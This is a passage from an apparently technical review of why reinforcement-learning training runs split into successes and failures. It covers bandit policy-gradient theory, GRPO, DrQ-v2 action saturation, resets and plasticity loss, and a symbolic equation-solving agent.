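Pulling an arm raises its probability only when its reward is above the baseline. In the bandit with rewards of 1 and 0.7, a baseline of 0.85 would make every pull helpful, because pulling the worse arm would reduce that arm's probability. Researchers usually choose baselines to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, but Chung and colleagues showed that this can lead the policy to settle on a worse arm. With three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the least variance can fall below 0.7, and the policy then settles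 on the second arm with positive probability. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has more variance but leads to the best arm with probability 1.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the failure result to any finite number of arms. The result assumes a softmax policy, actions sampled from that policy, noise-free rewards above 0 and at most 1, a single best arm, and a natural gradient without a baseline. Under these conditions, every arm, including the worst, has a positive chance of ending up with all the probability. The same holds for a variant that divides the gradient by its length.

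Mei and colleagues also proposed a general measure, the committal rate. If the agent pulls one arm forever and the total probability of the other arms shrinks like 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. An algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best arm only if no worse arm has a committal rate above 1. The plain gradient has a rate of exactly 1, and the natural gradient has an infinite rate. A low rate is not enough, because an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Under some further technical conditions, they proved that an algorithm can't both be guaranteed to find the best arm and converge faster than 1/t.

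The 2021 paper concludes that methods such as PPO, which it describes as descendants of the natural gradient, unavoidably require trying several seeds. That seems too strong, because PPO limits the size of its updates and normally subtracts an estimate of the policy's expected reward, and the failure theorem assumes neither. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that the natural gradient reaches the best policy if the baseline is the true expected reward. In the example bandit, that value is 0.7 + 0.3p, which is always above the worse arm's reward. PPO has to learn its estimate, though, and an estimate that is too low early in training could bring the problem back.

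There is some evidence that low baselines also cause trouble in tasks with many steps. Chung and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 nearby and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. With the lowest baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic and reached no goal within the time limit.

### Why finite runs still split under the plain gradient

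Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that a policy trained with the plain gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1, even with noisy rewards. Their proof requires bounded rewards, no two arms with the same mean, and a small constant learning rate, about 0.0008 for the bandit that pays 1 and 0.7. *Small steps no more* (2025) removed the limit on the learning rate. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proved the same convergence for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. These results don't contradict the failure theorems, which concern a different update rule.

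They also put no useful limit on how long convergence takes. In the example bandit, p is roughly 1/(1.4ηt) while the agent keeps pulling the worse arm, so the share of runs that have never tried the better arm falls roughly like t^(−1/(1.4η)). With η = 1, only about 0.4% of runs still haven't tried it after 1,000 pulls. With η = 10, a single bad first pull cuts p to 0.09%, and about 41% of runs have never tried the better arm after 1,000 pulls, 25% after a million and 16% after a billion. Every run will eventually succeed, but an experimenter who stopped at a million pulls would reasonably report that a large group had failed.

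*Small steps no more* reports simulations of a bandit with four arms, whose average rewards ranged from −0.4 to 0.2, using ten seeds at each learning rate and a million steps per run. All ten runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10, but one was still far from the best arm at a rate of 100, and three were at a rate of 1,000. Another run at a rate of 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered, so at least some plateaus are temporary.

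Baudry, Johnson and colleagues measured the split with far more runs in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*. Each of their two arms paid +1 or −1, with an average of 0.1 for one arm and 0 for the other. They trained 10,000 agents at each of four learning rates and counted those that lost more reward over the whole run than an agent pulling arms at random would.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 pulls | After 10,000 pulls | After 20,000 pulls |
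|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Equal to the gap | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Twice the gap | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Five times the gap | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Based on their proofs, Baudry and colleagues conjecture that on hard problems a measure of failure shrinks like t^(−gap/η), where t is the number of pulls. The results in the table fit this well. When η is five times the gap, doubling the number of pulls should multiply the failed share by 0.87, and the observed factor is 0.88 for both doublings. When η is twice the gap, the predicted factor is 0.71 and the observed factors are 0.71 and 0.67.

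In a second experiment, with ten arms, total losses at the end of training were clearly bimodal, and about 30% of runs failed at the highest learning rate. So runs can split into two groups even without a neural network, a simulator or a multi-step task.

A small enough learning rate prevents most of these failures, but the threshold depends on the gap between the arms, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. The threshold is close to the gap itself with two arms, but it can be much lower with more. The guarantee in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) requires a learning rate on the order of the smallest gap squared, divided by the product of the largest gap and the logarithm of the number of steps.

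### Waiting for the first reward

Early commitment happens because updates push the policy toward the wrong action. In many tasks, almost everything the agent tries earns zero reward, which doesn't change the policy when there is no baseline. The result then depends on whether the agent ever happens to succeed.

Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and the policy does not change, the chance of no success in N attempts is (1 − q)^N, or approximately e^(−qN). *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) uses this formula for language-model agents. Suppose q is 0.00001 and each training step uses 256 attempts. In 200 steps the agent makes 51,200 attempts, with 0.512 expected successes, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−0.512), or about 40%. The other 60% of runs have received no reward.

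| Training steps | Expected successes | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 200 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 400 | 1.02 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 2.56 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 5.12 | 99.4% |

The split is most even at about 270 steps and has almost disappeared by 2,000. Doubling the budget squares the failure rate, so failures decline far faster than under early commitment. If this kind of waiting had caused Baudry and colleagues' 19.9% failure rate at the highest learning rate, doubling the number of pulls would have reduced it to about 4%, but it fell only to 17.6%.

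Everything here depends on q staying constant. In exploration collapse, the policy becomes less varied before it has found the reward, and q falls. If q halves every 100 steps in the example, the expected number of successes never exceeds 0.37, however long training lasts. About 69% of runs then never find the reward. The mathematics is the same as for commitment: a run can miss something forever if its chances of finding it add up to a finite number. (Whether variety really does fall this way in language models is a question for measurement.)

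### Groups that give no gradient

Under GRPO, a run without successes usually doesn't move at all. The algorithm scores each answer by its advantage, which *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. The update multiplies each answer's advantage by the direction that makes that answer more likely, then adds up the results. If one answer in a group of eight is right and scores 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.125. The right answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer has an advantage of -0.125, so the update favors the right one. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

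One exception is the KL penalty in many GRPO setups, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that when all rewards in a group are equal, this penalty is the only term that still contributes to the update. It can change the policy, but it carries no information about the task.

If each answer is independently right with probability q, a group of G answers has a 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G chance of being useful, meaning that it contains both right and wrong answers. For groups of eight, *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives this chance as 99.2% when q is 50% and 33.7% when q is 5%. When q is very small, the chance is about Gq, so a group of eight has a 0.008% chance when q is 0.00001. At that q, larger groups don't help if the total number of attempts is fixed. Splitting 256 attempts into either 32 groups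 of eight or 4 groups of 64 gives about 0.0026 useful groups per step.

In the bandit with rewards of 1 and 0.7, GRPO's baseline prevents the self-reinforcement that causes early commitment. A group that samples only the worse arm produces no update, and a mixed group always raises the probability of the better arm. A GRPO run could still get stuck on the worse arm, but only if its groups stop producing updates. Noisy rewards, or many prompts sharing one network, could make early commitment possible again.

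A small q is also hard to measure in advance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) samples each prompt 256 times to find those the model almost never solves. Zero successes in 256 samples shows only that q is below about 0.012, with 95% confidence. In the example, nearly every run would find a reward in its first step if q were 0.012, but 60% would still have found none after 200 steps if q were 0.00001, and both values fit that result.

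A single success may not be enough for a run to learn a rare action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle whose right answer they knew exactly. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups in which that action won, which they could calculate before training, predicted which runs would learn it. A run had even odds of learning the action when this number was about 35. If one winning group were enough, the number would need to be only 0.69. The prediction held for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. Changing the learning rate, optimizer or model size moved the threshold, but the expected number of winning groups still determined the outcome.

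A toy calculation suggests where such a number could come from. Suppose each success multiplies q by 1.1. The expected waits are then 1/q, 1/(1.1q), 1/(1.21q) and so on, which add up to 11/q, so a typical run takes off after the time in which 11 successes would be expected at the original rate. If each success raised q by 3%, the figure would be about 35. Adding many small waits also averages out their variation. In the 1.1 case, the standard deviation of the total wait is 22% of its mean, compared with 100% for a single wait. If this is right, smaller updates delay learning but make runs take off closer together, and fewer training budgets produce a split. The model assumes that nothing pushes q back down between successes, which may well be false when one network learns many prompts.

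### Basins and the boundaries between them

The third explanation treats expected return as a landscape over the network's parameters and training as a noisy climb. A local optimum is a peak from which every small change lowers the return, even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. Each peak has a basin, the region from which uphill paths lead to it. A plateau is a region so flat that the gradient gives almost no direction. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the return rises toward a peak on either side and falls along the line between them. The gradient is zero there, as it is at a peak, but a small push is enough to send a run up either side.

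The two-armed bandit's expected reward, 0.7 + 0.3p, always increases with z, so it has a plateau but no second peak. A run that followed the exact gradient would therefore reach the better arm from any starting point, though it could take a very long time. Mei and colleagues proved in 2023 that, on some problems, a run keeps at least 90% of the gap to the best arm for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's initial probability.

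A plateau can therefore look like a basin when training is short. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) models learning when only a narrow range of behavior earns reward. In its simplest case, learning time grows exponentially with the distance between the initial behavior and the rewarded one. When the agent can also learn from highly variable inputs, the time grows roughly as the cube of that distance. Even with cubic growth, starting 10% farther away makes learning take about 33% longer. The initial weights set the distance, so one seed could learn within a fixed training budget while another that started almost the same runs out of time.

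Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives a precise model of a boundary. There are two good arms, separated by a tiny gap Δ, and many bad ones. At first the policy moves probability from the bad arms to the good ones. Both good arms benefit, but the agent pulls the more probable one more often, so it gains faster. With z again as the difference between the two good arms' parameters, and time measured by how quickly the bad arms lose probability, the early change in z is approximately

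Δ + tanh(z/2) + √η × random noise

The tanh term has the same sign as z, so it pushes runs away from zero. Without noise, the balance point would be at about z = −2Δ, and every run would choose the better arm because runs start at zero, just above that point. With noise, the better arm's chance of winning depends, in this approximation, only on 2Δ/√η. When Δ is 0.002, that chance is about 52% if η is 0.01 and about 98% if η is 0.000004.

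By the time the bad arms have almost no probability, one good arm has nearly all of it. Lattimore describes this as picking a winner at random. With enough arms and a learning rate well above Δ², a constant share of runs stays with the worse arm throughout a very long training period. These runs are not stuck permanently, because the policy gradient does eventually learn at any fixed learning rate.

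This split would hardly show in a histogram of scores, because the two groups' rewards differ by only 0.002. Scores form two peaks only when the solutions differ clearly in quality, as may happen in memory tasks. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a local optimum in which the agent ignores a cue it needs to remember. With two of the memory architectures, most seeds escaped this optimum through ordinary random exploration and some did not, which produced a bimodal distribution. Adding an exploration bonus made no difference on that task.

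### What each model predicts

The table assumes an idealized version of each model, with a constant q in the waiting model and two real peaks with small noise in the basin model.

| Change to the experiment | Early commitment | Waiting for a reward | Basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | The failure rate falls slowly with the plain gradient; with the natural gradient and a low baseline, it never reaches zero | The failure rate falls exponentially | The failure rate stays the same once runs have settled |
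| Give every run the same initial weights | Runs still split | Runs still split | Runs agree, unless the shared start is near a boundary |
| Add exploration | Fewer runs fail if the agent keeps trying the neglected action | Raising q tenfold has the same effect as training ten times as long | Little changes unless the policy crosses the boundary |
| Restart a failed run from a checkpoint with a new seed | Early checkpoints give mixed results; late ones nearly always fail | Every checkpoint gives the same odds as a fresh run of the same length | Every checkpoint well inside the worse basin fails |

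Longer training is the easiest way to test the waiting model, but it is less useful for distinguishing commitment from basins. 100 runs would be too few to detect a decline like the one in Baudry and colleagues' experiment, from 19.9% to 17.6%.

Forcing the agent to try neglected actions better distinguishes runs that stopped exploring from runs stuck at a local peak. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient finds the best arm with any bounded baseline if a separate sampling policy keeps every arm's probability from shrinking as fast as 1/√t and the updates correct for the difference between that policy and the one being learned. A run at a local peak would not benefit in the same way, because the extra samples would improve its estimate of the gradient, but the gradient would still point toward that peak.

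Restarting from scratch helps under all three models as long as the initial weights change too, so its success is little evidence about the cause. If 30% of runs fail, four independent runs all fail only 0.8% of the time. Mei and colleagues (2021) make the same argument for running several copies of a fast but unreliable algorithm and keeping the best.

Restarting one failed run from a series of its checkpoints shows how its chance of success changes during training. Under the waiting model, a run that has found no reward in 100 steps has the same 23% chance of finding one in the next 100 as a new run. If exploration has collapsed, the chance is lower and falls further at later checkpoints. That gradual decline would look much like commitment, so an experimenter would also need to check whether the failed run had ever received a reward.

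## Experiments that change one thing and rerun

The models of commitment, waiting and basins predict different results when an experimenter changes one part of training and reruns it. The most careful experiments of this kind are several years old and cover a single agent. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied DrQ-v2, which learns to move simulated bodies from camera images. Its actor network turns an image into an action, and its critic network estimates the return that will follow. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimates.

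### Forty runs per task

Bjorck and colleagues picked the five DeepMind Control tasks on which earlier results had varied most relative to their mean, and trained 40 agents on each for 1,000 episodes. The clearest split came on walker-walk, a two-legged walking task. Several runs had learned nothing by episode 500, and most of those still hadn't by episode 1,000. The mean score was 769 and the standard deviation 350. If the successful runs scored about 960, as they did in later experiments, the two-group formula gives about nine failures out of 40.

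In the runs that Bjorck and colleagues examined closely, including one that failed, rewards were above zero from the beginning, so these failures don't look like agents waiting for a first reward. The timing also doesn't fit a lucky event that is equally likely at every step. Most runs had taken off by episode 500, so at a constant rate most of the remaining runs should have taken off in the next 500 episodes, but most did not.

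### Same start, different outcome

The random initial weights and the first batch of experience were two obvious possible causes of the differences between runs. To test them, Bjorck and colleagues prepared ten combinations of the two for each task and started two runs from each combination. The paired runs had independent randomness in everything else, such as the environment, the exploratory actions and the choice of minibatches. If some starting points led to better results, a good run's partner should also have tended to do well, but the correlation between partners was close to zero on all five tasks.

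This correlation estimates the share of the variance between runs that the common starting point explains on its own. Ten pairs are too few to estimate it well, since they often give a correlation of 0.3 in either direction even when there is no true relationship. Averaging over the course of training helps little, because a failed run tends to stay failed. Noise in the final evaluation also pulls the correlation toward zero. By Bjorck and colleagues' figures, that noise makes up about a third of the variance on reacher-hard, but only 0.2% on walker-walk. All 50 pairs are enough to rule out initial weights as the main cause, but not to rule out a modest contribution.

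The result refutes the idea of lucky initial weights but provides very little evidence about early commitment. Runs on the two-armed bandit all start with the same policy and commit early, yet the correlation between paired runs would be exactly zero. In the DrQ-v2 experiment, the experience that paired runs shared was 4,000 frames, or four episodes out of 1,000, which the agent collected with random actions. The runs separated before the first update and before the policy chose any actions. The experiment therefore rules out only the version of early commitment in which those four random episodes determine the outcome.

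A better test would be to make two copies of a run at each of episodes 10, 50, 100 and 500, continue each copy with fresh randomness, and see how late the split has to be before both copies tend to end up with the same outcome. On walker-walk, copies made at episode 500 should match fairly well, since most of the runs that were stuck at that point stayed stuck. Bjorck and colleagues did not run this test, so their experiment doesn't show when in those 500 episodes the outcome becomes hard to change.

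### Explanations that did not hold up

Bjorck and colleagues took trained policies and replaced a growing share of their actions with random ones. Scores declined gradually on every task, so good policies tolerate a fair number of mistakes. This counts against the idea that an agent must find a good policy early or not at all because the tasks are so delicate. It is weaker evidence than the paired runs, because the experiment only tested behavior near a good policy and an untrained agent starts far from one.

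Poor vision was another possible cause of the variation between runs. An agent that cannot yet extract useful features from images may behave badly, and bad behavior produces uninformative images. Bjorck and colleagues gave new agents the image-processing layers of an above-average run, taken at episode 500. In other runs they added a self-supervised task, which trains the same layers without using rewards, for the first 10,000 or 20,000 steps. Neither change reduced the variation much. The standard deviation, averaged over the five tasks, was 181 for the original agent and between 174 and 220 for the four variants. On walker-walk, it rose in all four variants.

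### Saturated actions

The explanation that survived concerns the last step of the actor. For each joint, the actor computes a number x, and the function tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, since a motor can push only so hard. The action is a = tanh(x). To improve the actor's parameters θ, training follows the critic's estimate Q backward through this function:

dQ/dθ = (dQ/da) × (1 − tanh²(x)) × (dx/dθ)

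The middle factor is the derivative of tanh. At x = 0.5, tanh(x) is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. At x = 5, tanh(x) is 0.9999 and the factor is 0.00018, more than 4,000 times smaller. When an actor's activations have grown this large, the tanh is saturated. The actor pushes every joint at almost full force, and the gradient that could correct it is close to zero.

All the walker runs seem to have started in roughly this state, with an average action size close to 1 and very small actor gradients. Most escaped, some of them late, and their scores then rose steadily. In the failed runs, the average action size stayed near 1 throughout. Saturation at the start therefore does not predict which runs fail, and Bjorck and colleagues don't explain why only some escape.

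DrQ-v2 adds its exploration noise after the tanh, so a saturated agent still tries varied actions but barely learns from them. The failure is therefore not exploration collapse. The closest match among the models is a plateau that some runs leave too late or not at all.

### Which fixes worked

Saturation might accompany failure without causing it, so Bjorck and colleagues tried to prevent it and reran the training. They preferred penultimate normalization, which divides the feature vector in the network's last hidden layer by its length, so that the length is always 1. This stops x, a weighted sum of those features, from growing just because the features do. They also tried a small penalty on x², a direct limit on the actor's output, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread.

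The other changes were more general ways to stabilize training. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch its input, learning-rate warmup starts training with tiny steps, and gradient clipping caps the size of each gradient. A final variant began training with the last layer's weights 100 times smaller. The original agent's figures come from 40 runs per task, and the others come from ten runs per task.

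| Change | Walker-walk mean | Walker-walk standard deviation | Mean over five tasks | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 769 | 350 | 405 | 181 |
| Penalty on x² | 956 | 15 | 468 | 100 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor only | 957 | 8 | 478 | 84 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor and critic | 962 | 7 | 568 | 92 |
| Layer normalization | 952 | 14 | 507 | 142 |
| Limit on the actor's output | 952 | 17 | 438 | 85 |
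| Spectral normalization | 776 | 128 | 279 | 105 |
| Learning-rate warmup | 670 | 423 | 384 | 169 |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | 676 | 425 | 351 | 188 |
| Gradient clipping at 10 | 679 | 426 | 326 | 197 |
| Smaller final weights | 386 | 444 | 279 | 199 |

Five of the changes eliminated the walker failures. At the original failure rate, ten runs without a failure would occur by luck about 8% of the time, so the result for any one change is weak evidence, but luck doesn't explain all 50 runs. The penalty's result is especially informative because its coefficient was only 0.000001. At x = 10, the derivative of tanh is about 0.000000008 and the slope of the penalty is 0.00002, so even this weak penalty is enough to pull x toward zero where the ordinary gradient has vanished.

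The unsuccessful changes help narrow down the cause. Warmup and clipping make training gentler in general, but they did not fix the walker failures. Shrinking the final weights made x small at the start, yet the mean fell so far that more than half of those runs probably failed. So training itself presumably drives the activations up, rather than an unlucky draw of large initial weights. Tripling the usual learning rate also lowered the original agent's walker mean to 330, which suggests that about two runs in three failed.

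Bjorck and colleagues then combined penultimate normalization of both networks, the penalty, and the 10,000 steps of self-supervised training, and ran 40 new seeds per task. The average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82, and the mean rose from 405 to 594. On walker-walk, the standard deviation was 6, and the agent still scored about 960 at 30 times the usual learning rate. Across 21 tasks, the combined agent cut the average standard deviation by more than half.

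Much of the remaining spread came from tasks with rare rewards. DrQ-v2 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating value. But if rewards are almost always zero and one critic outputs only zeros, the lower estimate is zero, and the other critic learns to output zeros too. Bjorck and colleagues instead trained the critics with the average of the two estimates and continued the self-supervised task throughout training. With these changes, the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks fell to less than a third of the original. They had developed the fixes on seven of those tasks, so this figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The combined agent did worse than the original on two tasks, cheetah-run and quadruped-walk.

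These results are strong evidence that saturation is a necessary step toward failure for this agent on walker-walk, but they do not show what causes the saturation. The penalty and the actor-only normalization left the critic's design unchanged, but the critic could still be the cause. An untrained critic whose estimates rise with the size of the action would push the actor toward saturation, and blocking saturation would prevent the failure whether or not the critic was responsible.

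Even this one agent had a problem besides saturation. Normalizing the critic as well as the actor raised the mean on finger-turn from 373 to 606 and on reacher-hard from 702 to 893. On reacher-hard, the critic's estimates swung wildly early in training without this change but grew steadily with it.

### The same fix in other algorithms

Tanaka and Mahmood repeated their PPO and SAC experiments with layer normalization, penultimate normalization or both, and left every other setting at its default. They compared the median score and the range of the middle 90% of runs. For PPO, the changes generally narrowed the range or raised the median, and using both worked best. For SAC, the range mostly stayed the same or grew.

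That is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if normalization helped by preventing saturation. SAC passes its actions through tanh, as DrQ-v2 does, while PPO in its usual form has no tanh at the output. SAC's bonus for varied actions may already prevent saturation, leaving normalization nothing to fix. The settings that suit the original SAC may also be wrong for the normalized version. PPO must have benefited in some other way, perhaps from smoother updates, but the experiment doesn't identify how. Penultimate normalization is therefore reasonable to try, but an improvement from it doesn't show that saturation was the problem.

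### Early overfitting and resets

In a second line of experiments, researchers attribute failure to what the agent learns first. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the primacy bias as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". They collected 100 data points with SAC on a task where a four-legged body has to run, updated the networks 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed normal training. The agents had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

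Nikishin and colleagues next tested whether poor data was limiting the agent. They trained SAC with nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it did badly on the same task. They then gave the experience it had collected to a new agent with fresh weights and the same settings, and the new agent improved quickly. If poor data had been limiting the first agent, the second should have struggled too. For agents that store their experience, this counts against the simplest form of early commitment, in which a bad policy is trapped by the data it generates. The result has less bearing on PPO, which keeps no such store.

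As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues reset some or all of the network's weights at regular intervals and kept the stored experience. Scores dropped after each reset, then recovered within a few thousand steps and often went higher. Across a set of control tasks, the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) rose from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2. Resets helped even when they drew the new weights with the same seed. This supports the conclusion from the paired runs, because a network can fail at first and later succeed from the same initial weights with better data.

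A successful reset shows that the fault lay in the networks and not in the stored experience. It doesn't show what the fault was, because resetting erases overfitting, saturated activations and absurd value estimates all at once.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the experiment of overtraining on early data and reached a different diagnosis. With 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates, the critic's estimates exploded, even for actions it had trained on. An overfitted critic would have been accurate on those actions. The agents could also recover, though slowly. They then divided the critic's last features by their length, the same operation as penultimate normalization. This kept the estimates at a sensible level, and the agents began learning immediately after the overtraining, without a reset.

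In normal training with 32 updates per step, the critic's estimates exploded at arbitrary times, not just near the start, so "primacy" may be the wrong word for much of this problem. Resetting the normalized agents still improved them at that update rate, so exploding estimates were not the only problem. Resetting only the actor produced part of the gain.

Early data could still have too much influence through the way agents reuse it. At step n, a uniform draw gives each of the n stored experiences an equal chance. With β draws per step, the expected number of times that training uses an experience from step t, up to step N, is

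β × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ β ln(N/t)

Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* that resets do not correct this imbalance. With β at 2,560, as in their test, a million steps of training would use an experience from step 1,000 about 17,700 times and one from the halfway point about 1,800 times. When they made old experiences less likely to be drawn and also enlarged the critic during training, final scores on two tasks were 53% and 27% higher than with resets alone. Because they made both changes together, the gain does not isolate the effect of old data. The imbalance is also the same in every run, so it could amplify early luck but could not by itself cause seeds to differ.

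The newest use of the term is in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which extends it to language models, where the early experience is the text the model was trained on before reinforcement learning began. The same objection applies more strongly here, because runs that start from the same pretrained model all share that experience.

### Newer tests of the rival causes

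Many researchers now describe these failures as loss of plasticity, meaning that a network can no longer learn as well as a fresh one. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity directly. They gave a network a fixed number of updates to learn a small random change to its outputs, and tested how much of the change it learned. They trained SAC on three tasks with added noise and five seeds per condition. On quadruped-run, most runs that learned nothing had lost nearly all their plasticity, and under heavy noise the critic's estimates exploded. On humanoid-walk, many agents failed with only a mild loss of plasticity and no comparable explosion in the critic's estimates, so the cause of failure seems to depend on the task.

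Resets alone also outperformed resets combined with layer normalization at every level of observation noise. Combining two fixes that each help does not necessarily help more, perhaps because both fix the same problem.

Most of these studies compare averages over five or ten runs, so they show that a change helps but not that it eliminates a group of failed runs. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* by counting failed runs. They trained SAC with unusually wide networks and four updates per step on Walker2d, another walking task, and stopped any run whose critic loss exploded. This happened within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 runs. They then ran 32 new seeds twice, with and without layer normalization in the critic. The loss exploded in 17 of the runs without normalization and in none of the runs with it.

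That is convincing evidence that normalization prevents the explosion, but normalization did not produce better agents. In the 15 pairs where neither run exploded, the median return was 85 with normalization and 252 without. The exploding runs also had not been worse at walking before they exploded. In the first 64 runs, the median best return was 486 for the runs that exploded and 424 for the rest. A lower failure rate under one definition of failure can therefore come with worse results on the task.

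Bu and colleagues also tried resets on HalfCheetah, a running task on which no critic exploded. The runs with resets ended ahead in all six pairs. Resets can evidently improve runs that were already learning, so a higher average with resets is not enough to show that they rescued failed runs.

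## What differs inside successful and failed runs

Comparing what failed and successful runs did can also reveal why they split. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, made this comparison for a PPO agent that solves equations one step at a time. Each action applies an operation, such as division, using part of the current equation, and the reward is the resulting drop in the equation's complexity. Some equations need only rearranging, but four families (quadratic, cubic, quartic and exponential) also need a substitution. To solve ax² + bx + c = 0, for instance, the agent has to replace x with y − b/(2a). The agent decides when to substitute, and a separate trained component supplies the formula.

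### Stalled runs solved mostly easy equations

O'Keeffe's larger benchmark has 10,000 training equations, and a run's score is the share of held-out equations it solves. None of the 31 runs across the baseline configuration and seven variants scored between 0.10 and 0.27. O'Keeffe calls runs below this gap stalled and runs above it escaping.

The baseline runs alone seem to divide less clearly into successes and failures. Two of the five stalled. The other three averaged 0.47, with scores ranging from 0.27 to 0.83, so the remaining run must have scored about 0.31. The widest gap among the five scores is therefore between 0.31 and 0.83, and two of the three runs that did not stall solved only about 30% of the equations.

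O'Keeffe classified the equations that runs solved during training. In escaping runs, each substitution family made up 20% to 25% of the solved equations, and the easiest class in training, which needs no substitution, made up about 10%. In stalled runs, that easiest class made up at least 85%, yet these runs solved almost none of its held-out equations. In 81% of the unsolved cases in this class, the agent ended up repeating one action, and in 12% it ended up alternating between two.

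This looks like early commitment. The agent stores its successful solutions and trains on them again, so a run whose first successes are all easy equations gets extra practice at those. Another part of the program counteracts this by picking equations less often once the agent has solved them many times. But the 85% figure is close to a restatement of the failure. If two runs each solve ten easy equations, and one also solves 90 that need a substitution while the other solves just one, the easy class makes up 10% of the solved cases in the first run and 91% in the second, although both handle easy equations identically. The concentration would be better evidence of a cause if it appeared before the scores separated, but O'Keeffe does not report its timing.

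O'Keeffe also checked three other explanations. Neither stalled nor escaping runs had any dormant neurons, which are neurons that barely respond to any input. The networks' internal representations had not collapsed either. In one stalled run (score 0.03) and one escaping run (0.81), equations from the same family formed clear clusters. This is weak evidence, because equations in a family are so similar in structure that an untrained network might cluster them too. O'Keeffe notes that the fault could also lie in the layers that choose actions.

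In the remaining check, O'Keeffe trained three runs on a set with extra equations from the easiest class. All three stalled on the standard test, with a mean of 0.04. O'Keeffe concludes that changing the data would not fix the split, but the result could also mean that too much easy practice is enough to cause a stall. Neither reading is secure, because 0.04 is lower than the other figures imply. Training on the skewed set produced a score of 0.93 on its own matching test, and the easiest class makes up a fifth of the standard test, so a policy that had mastered that class should have scored about 0.19 on the standard test.

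### Attempts to prevent the stalls

Rerunning training with a change is a better test of a cause than comparing finished runs. O'Keeffe tried seven changes on the large benchmark, including several to the curriculum, the rule for choosing which equations the agent practices.

| Change | Runs | Escaping runs | Mean score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Practice classes where the agent is improving | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
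| The same, plus a bonus for neglected classes | 8 | 6 | 0.63 |
| The same as the row for improving classes, with other adjustments | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of 0.3 for repeating an action | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Penalty of 1.0 for repeating an action | 3 | 1 (another crashed) | 0.11 |
| Practice improving classes, with a penalty of 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| More equations from the easiest class | 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

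The most promising curriculum gives each class a practice weight proportional to

recent progress on the class + 2 × √(log T / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has practiced that class and T is the total. The bonus term grows when the agent neglects a class, which should prevent the concentration on easy equations. Six of eight runs escaped, compared with three of five for the baseline. The difference is nowhere near significant (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 1), and reliably telling a 75% success rate from a 60% one would take about 150 runs of each.

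Even the 6 of 8 is probably an overestimate. O'Keeffe screened every change with three runs and added five more for this curriculum because all three had escaped. Of the five added runs, three escaped, the same as the baseline. The other two stalled and then crashed with a numerical error.

The curriculum may have improved the runs that escaped without changing the failure rate much, though more runs are needed to confirm this. With the curriculum, the runs that escaped scored between 0.69 and 0.91, compared with 0.27 to 0.83 for the three baseline runs that escaped.

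The penalty for repeating an action is a good example of treating a symptom. Repetition was the most visible sign of failure, yet only one of the nine runs with such a penalty escaped. On a smaller benchmark, with 916 training equations, a weaker penalty of 0.1 seems to have caused stalls. Three of eight runs with that penalty stalled in one experiment. In a separate control, O'Keeffe trained the full agent on three seeds with and without the penalty:

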